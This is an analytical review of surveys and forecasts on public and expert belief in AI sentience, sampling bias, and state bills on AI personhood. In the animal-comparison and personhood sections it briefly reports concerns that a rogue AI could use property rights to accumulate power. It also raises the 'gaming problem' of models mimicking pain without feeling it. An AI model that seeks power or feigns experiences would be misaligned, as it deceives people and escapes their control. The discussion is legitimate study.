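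| Study | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | Probability that an AI with subjective experience exists | Median 5%, average 16% |
| Anthis and colleagues, 2023 | Whether any sentient AI exists | One in five say yes |
| Colombatto and Fleming, 2024 | How much consciousness ChatGPT has | 67% say at least some |

Much of the contradiction goes away when the answers are compared by the same standard. The 67% includes everyone who attributed any consciousness to ChatGPT, however little. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, at least half of the public put the probability that current AI has experiences at 5% or more, so a majority there also did not rule it out. Most Americans see some chance that AI is conscious, and most think it very unlikely. Colombatto's statement goes too far, because a person who rates ChatGPT slightly above zero does not regard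 its consciousness as a reality.

AIMS respondents had to choose between "yes", "no" and "not sure". Someone who puts the probability at 5% will probably say "no", and someone who puts it at 40% may say "not sure". Only people with a high estimate are likely to say "yes", so one in five people answering "yes" is consistent with a low median and a much higher average.

The same issue arises with experts. Will and colleagues report that Moradi and others found that around half of 553 academics attributed some degree of consciousness to current language models. This result differs less from the AI researchers' 1% median than it seems to, because someone who answers 1% has not ruled out consciousness either. The academics also came from many disciplines, and their belief systems predicted their answers far better than their technical knowledge did.

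Forecasts are just as sensitive to wording. The median AIMS respondent in 2023 expected sentient AI in five years, while the public in the 2024 survey gave it a 50% chance by 2050. The AIMS question began, "If you had to guess, how many years from now", which invites a single quick number. Dreksler and colleagues asked for dates at three levels of probability, which encourages people to think about how unsure they are.

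Support for a ban varies even more. Support for banning sentient AI in 2023 was 69% in the Sentience Institute's summary but 62% in a later report by its researchers. They ran two surveys that year, the regular wave and one described as a supplement in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), so the two figures may come from different questions or samples. Both are about twice the 31% of the public who favoured a government ban in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues.

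Part of this gap arises because AIMS excludes people who answer "No opinion" before calculating percentages. Dreksler and colleagues report 31% for a ban and 41% against, with 28% on neither side. Excluding that 28% raises support to 43%. The choice of statement makes a similar difference. For the statement that developers should never build such systems, 41% were in favor and 31% against, which becomes 57% support under the same rule. The same share backed a ban when AIMS surveyed people later in 2024 on Prolific, the platform that Dreksler and colleagues used.

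These questions don't measure how much people care about AI welfare compared with other problems. The newsletter also describes a Clearer Thinking study in which 403 Americans considered 16 concerns about AI, and the suffering of AI systems came last by a substantial margin. As with extinction, people may agree that AI welfare deserves attention when they consider it alone but still rank it below nearly everything else.

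### How the choice of sample affects the answers

Much of the research on this subject, including the work on scepticism about digital sentience, uses participants from Prolific. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, checked how far this affects the results. In November and December 2024 they gave the AIMS survey to 1,510 Americans from Prolific and to 1,099 recruited through Ipsos and other survey companies. They used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. They also balanced the Ipsos sample by education, income and region.

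The Prolific and Ipsos samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. On Prolific, 11% believed that sentient AI already exists and 57% supported banning its development, compared with 17% and 66% in the Ipsos sample. Prolific participants expressed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk from it. They were also more educated, more liberal, less religious and more familiar with AI. Sixty-four percent of them had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample.

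Correcting for these differences would close little of the gap in moral concern, because Pauketat and colleagues found that factors outside their statistical model accounted for about 96% of it. People with more exposure to AI tended to show more moral concern for it, so the Prolific sample's greater familiarity with AI should have led to a higher score, but the sample scored lower.

This affects how to read the findings of Caviola and his co-authors. Dreksler and colleagues call their public sample nationally representative, but they recruited it through Prolific with quotas for the same four traits. If the AIMS comparison applies here too, their figures probably understate how many Americans believe current AI is sentient and how many support bans. The ant-level ratings may also be somewhat too low. Comparisons within an experiment, such as the effect of telling people that experts consider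 an AI conscious, are more reliable.

The Ipsos sample may also be unrepresentative. Its members joined survey panels too, and although they match the census on education and income, they may still think about AI differently from other Americans. Pauketat and colleagues show that the source of participants can change an estimate by several points, but the true national figure could lie outside the range between their two samples' estimates.

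## How the findings are used in debates about AI governance and digital minds

A survey of attitudes to AI does not by itself support any policy. Suppose someone argues that governments should prepare for a conflict over AI rights because Americans already disagree about whether AI could have feelings. They would also need a forecast of how opinion will change, a reason to expect disagreement to become conflict, and a judgment about what governments ought to do. Caviola and Schubert have both written about how to make such forecasts.

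### Forecasting the public's response

In *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, Caviola (2025) asks whether the scepticism about AI sentience found in surveys will last. He thinks it could be weakened by *social AI*, systems that companies design to meet people's emotional and social needs. Users who see a system as a friend or partner may also come to believe that it has feelings. On the other hand, if companies had to pay sentient AI or let it rest, they and their customers would have a reason to deny that it was sentient. Religious leaders may also influence opinion. According to *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, an issue of the Digital Minds Newsletter, Pope Leo XIV wrote in his 2026 encyclical on AI that AI systems do not undergo experiences or feel joy or pain.

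Caviola describes three possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities. Most people may stay sceptical for a long time, acceptance may spread gradually, or society may remain divided and confused.

Public opinion may also differ from expert opinion. Caviola hypothesizes that laypeople go by what they can observe, such as a face, a voice or apparent emotion, while experts give more weight to how a system processes information. Experts have reason to distrust appearances. When an animal behaves as if it is in pain, pain is usually the best explanation, but a model that has learned to imitate humans may behave the same way without feeling anything. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem. The classic example of people attributing a mind to a machine on little evidence is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple scripts. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness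 Model* (2026) assesses ELIZA from several theoretical perspectives, and the highest probability of consciousness under any of them is 3%.

Experts and the public could also disagree in the other direction, if experts found signs of sentience in a system with no face or voice and the public ignored those signs. Or their views might converge, because laypeople defer to experts and experts share the public's instincts.

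Caviola's own experiments give only modest support to the idea that social AI will change people's minds. Participants still rated a human-like AI below an ant when they imagined interacting with it regularly for a year. In the AI Harm Game, the average rating of the AI's capacity to suffer rose only from 9.5 to 15.1 on a 100-point scale. If social AI does weaken scepticism, it will have to do so through real relationships, since brief or imagined encounters had little effect. Caviola finds this plausible because people are bad at predicting their own emotional reactions.

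He contrasts these low ratings with the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, in which the public's median estimate was a 90% chance that AI would have subjective experience by the end of the century. But that figure matches the result from the version of the survey that had no "never" option. Caviola advises caution about extrapolating from current data. His better reason for collecting it now is that later surveys will need a baseline.

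Schubert (2016) had earlier warned against a different kind of extrapolation. *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* describes a tendency to predict that people will drift into a foreseeable disaster without acting to prevent it. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, and fears about the Y2K computer bug. He suggests that the bias arises because it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will respond to it, and because people confuse predictions with warnings. Suppose a disaster is 50% likely if nobody acts, but there is an 80% chance that people will act and prevent it. A warning can truthfully mention the 50% risk, but the correct prediction is 10%. Someone with sleepwalk bias underestimates the chance that people will act, and so predicts a risk above 10%.

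For AI, this is a reason not to read too much into the low priority that Americans gave to preventing extinction in 2024, since they might change their minds quickly if the danger seemed close. But Schubert also lists conditions that make sleepwalking more likely, and several could apply to AI. The catastrophe may come too fast for anyone to react, conflicts may hinder cooperation, or the catastrophe may be hard to foresee, and he names artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a possible case of the last. He considers the bias only one reason to worry less, which other reasons could outweigh, and says it would be dangerous to reduce efforts against existential risk because of it.

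Schubert's evidence is a list of disasters that did not happen. One commenter offered the First World War, the Titanic and the 2008 financial crisis as counterexamples, and another pointed out that a real test would need a representative sample of predictions. Schubert replied that he was claiming only that people expect sleepwalking into disaster more often than it occurs, but without such a sample, that claim remains a guess.

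The possible suffering of AI systems is a particularly hard case for his optimism, because people could go on disagreeing about whether it had begun, whereas everyone can see a flood or a war.

Caviola thanks Schubert for comments on his paper but does not cite the essay. Both men argue about how people will behave in circumstances that do not exist yet, and present attitudes cannot settle that question.

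### What specialists expect

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) instead surveyed people who had thought about the subject, collecting forecasts from 67 people in February and March 2025. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. The other four claimed no specific expertise. The survey covered only digital minds whose capacity for welfare (how well or badly their lives can go) is at least roughly that of a typical human.

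Participants put the chance that digital minds are possible in principle at 90% and the chance that someone will eventually create them at 73%. Their median forecast gave a 4.5% chance that someone would create digital minds by 2025. The chance rose to 20% for 2030 and 40% for 2040, then to one in two for 2050 and 65% for the end of the century.

Participants forecast public opinion on the assumption that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, a scenario they thought less likely than not. They expected a substantial portion of the public to believe in digital minds within ten years of the first one's creation, but they also expected deep disagreement. They thought most people would significantly underestimate these systems' capacity for welfare, and they expected moderate support for basic protections from harm and limited support for full civil rights.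 Knowing a lot about consciousness or AI does not make someone good at predicting public opinion, and few of the participants were professional forecasters.

The Substack essay *Exorcising the Ghost in the Machine* objects that digital minds research is a small, closely connected field. It has perhaps fewer than sixty full-time researchers, many with similar training and worldviews, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The essay misreads Caviola and Saad's survey when it reports that 90% of researchers believe AI consciousness is possible. The 90% is the median probability participants gave that it is possible, not the share who believe it. Most participants also came from outside digital minds research. But the objection still applies, because Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital minds research groups and their own professional contacts. They acknowledge that they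 probably overrepresented people who find digital minds plausible or important, and put more weight on participants' reasoning than on the numbers.

Dreksler and colleagues' survey of AI researchers provides a rough check on the specialists' estimates. The AI researchers' median for 2100 was 70%, slightly above the specialists' 65%. The specialists could still be biased, because the stricter definition in their survey should have lowered their answers. Their estimate for the present was 4.5%, higher than the AI researchers' 1%.

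### The comparison with animals

In *What will society think about AI consciousness?*, a 2025 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Caviola, Jeff Sebo and Birch draw lessons for AI from how people treat animals, whose experiences are also hard to verify. Caviola develops the comparison in his own paper of the same year.

People care for pets while ignoring animals on factory farms. Similarly, users might want their AI companions to be happy, and even pay more for an assurance that the companions do not suffer, while giving no thought to AI systems that work in the background. Companies could respond by making companions look happy without changing anything inside them. People also tend to deny that animals have minds when admitting it would call their eating habits into question, and they may do the same with AI that is useful to them. Even where people accept that animals are sentient,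 they often give them little protection, so wider belief in AI sentience would not guarantee that people treated AI well.

The comparison between animals and AI systems fails in several ways. Similar behaviour in animals and humans is good evidence of similar experience because they share an evolutionary history, whereas AI systems behave like humans because developers train them to. Animals also cannot argue their own case, but most participants in the survey by Caviola and Saad expected many digital minds to claim, consistently and unprompted, that they have experiences or deserve legal protection. A company could also train a conscious system to deny that it has experiences.

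Giving animals rights poses little danger to humans, while property rights could help a hostile AI gain power. People may sympathize more with an AI that pleads for itself than with a pig, though they may sympathize less if they fear it. The way people treat animals is good evidence that affection and self-interest will influence how they treat AI, but it doesn't show which will be stronger.

### The dispute over AI personhood

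Caviola titled a 2024 essay *AI rights will divide us*, but in his 2025 paper he is less certain and treats lasting disagreement as one of three scenarios. He mentions the American Civil War in the paper but considers violence on that scale unlikely. As a sign of a potential divide, Caviola cites a study he did with Ladak in which 44% of participants thought AI could never have feelings, 25% thought it might and 31% were unsure.

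People can disagree about an issue they have barely considered without dividing into hostile groups. *Digital minds governance* summarizes interviews with 29 experts in early 2026. Interviewees described AI welfare as a very low-salience issue and thought neither the political left nor the right was particularly friendly or hostile to it.

Since 2022, legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills that deny AI legal personhood, declare that AI cannot be conscious, or both. Legal personhood is the ability to hold rights and duties under the law, as humans and corporations do. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed such bills. Idaho's, the earliest, was mainly a reaction to campaigns for the rights of nature and animals, and covered AI almost as an afterthought. Newer bills focus on AI. A Wisconsin bill would have barred AI systems from marrying or holding any other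 legal rights or responsibilities, and declared that they are not conscious, sentient or self-aware.

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* summarises a report on the bills and traces them to religious belief, concern about liability, worries about children's use of chatbots and other motives. Caviola lists a 2026 work with Austin Smith and Heather Alexander that is probably this report. The sponsor of an Oklahoma bill wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

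Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, argue that a legislature cannot settle a scientific dispute about consciousness by statute. They also think some form of legal status could prove useful, and cite Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who suggest letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts. A system with assets and goals has something to lose, so a court could punish it for breaking the law by taking its money or its access to computing power. The court could do this even if the system felt nothing, just as courts can fine corporations, which have no feelings. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in a paper on Google DeepMind's site, similarly treat personhood as a bundle of obligations that society can assign without first resolving whether an AI is conscious.

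Alexander and Caviola concede that property rights might help a rogue AI accumulate power, and that a company could create huge numbers of digital voters. They would prefer narrow bans on things like AI voting or marriage, and doubt that today's language models should have legal personhood.

The case for bills that deny AI rights and legal responsibility does not depend on public opinion, and the surveys would not clearly support it if it did. Dreksler and colleagues found little support for giving AI civil and political rights, even when respondents were asked to assume it was conscious, so a ban on AI voting would probably be popular. But strong majorities wanted such an AI to be held accountable for its actions, which fits poorly with a bill that denies AI any legal responsibility. Even so, someone could hold a conscious AI morally responsible and still want its developer to pay the damages.

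The two sides disagree largely about what happens if legislators wait. Alexander and Caviola warn that laws can be hard to undo, but they also say the bans have little immediate impact, because AI has no legal rights to lose. The bans' main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, gives supporters a reason to want this. He thinks current social and legal trends point towards AI personhood eventually being recognised in some form, because law develops by analogy and a case could build on the rights of corporations. Some politicians are already moving that way. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined a plan for "non-human corporations" in June. If Ehrett is right, a court might recognise AI personhood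 before legislators act. The Regulatory Review article proposes a compromise for Oklahoma, a ban that expires after ten years unless legislators renew it.

All 27 experts who discussed the bills in *Digital minds governance* had concerns about them, though many doubted the bills would matter much. Almost all the interviewees opposed passing laws on digital minds now. One reason was that major laws to protect AI welfare could seem undemocratic without broader public support. Survey results are relevant to policy here because they help show what voters would accept as legitimate, though not what AI systems deserve.

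Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, opposes research on AI welfare. His alternative is the title of his essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) cites in its framework for assessing AI consciousness. He and Caviola have similar views on design, since Caviola also thinks an AI should not present itself as sentient if experts agree that it is not. But when experts disagree, Caviola wants companies to assess their systems and tell users about the uncertainty, which is difficult without research on the question.

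In the study with Ladak, telling participants that experts considered an AI sentient raised its average rating by only about five points out of 100. (Caviola's paper appears to print the two averages, 8.60 and 13.83, in the wrong order.) A critic might still fear that such research will persuade the public that machines are conscious, since years of news coverage could have a larger effect than one sentence in an experiment.

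In *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, a Google DeepMind paper, Bales and Gabriel (2026) ask how society could handle a disagreement about AI consciousness that research may not resolve. They favour continuing public deliberation, through which people might agree on policies even if they still disagree about consciousness. In the AI Harm Game, some participants who doubted that the AI could suffer still said that harming it was wrong or a sign of bad character. They could therefore agree on a rule against simulated torture with people who think the AI feels pain. Where no such agreement exists, Bales and Gabriel hope for compromises that give each side something.

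They acknowledge that deliberation is slow and hard to sustain. Its results may also be easy to influence. Caviola suggests citizens' assemblies guided by experts, but he and Allen found that a short conversation with a chatbot could raise people's concern for digital humans. The choice of speakers and briefing papers could likewise affect what an assembly decides.

### Citation, advocacy and influence

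Other researchers cite this work. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) lists the expert forecasts, the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, and Caviola's 2025 paper in its bibliography. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent research, repeats the experts' forecasts for 2025 and 2050. At least five later posts about AI risk link to Schubert's essay on sleepwalk bias. These citations show that people in the field know the work, but they don't show that anyone outside the field has acted on it.

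Caviola also tries to influence policy directly, through his article with Alexander and the recommendations in his papers. In *Cambridge Digital Minds*, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's announcement of the initiative he leads, he said he wanted to build the field "while we still have time to shape the outcome". The initiative runs a residential fellowship with PRISM and the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Caviola therefore measures and forecasts public opinion, helps to train new researchers and argues about legislation. Such overlap is common in a young field, but it means policymakers should not treat his advocacy as independent support for his research.

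There is no documented case of these findings or the extinction studies changing a law or a company's policy. Idaho passed its law before any of the AI surveys by Caviola and his co-authors, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports little input from experts on any of the bills. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assesses its models' welfare, but when Caviola and Saad first reported their forecasts, they described that work as already under way. According to MINT Lab, digital minds are almost entirely absent from major governance frameworks, including the statement from the Paris AI Action Summit.
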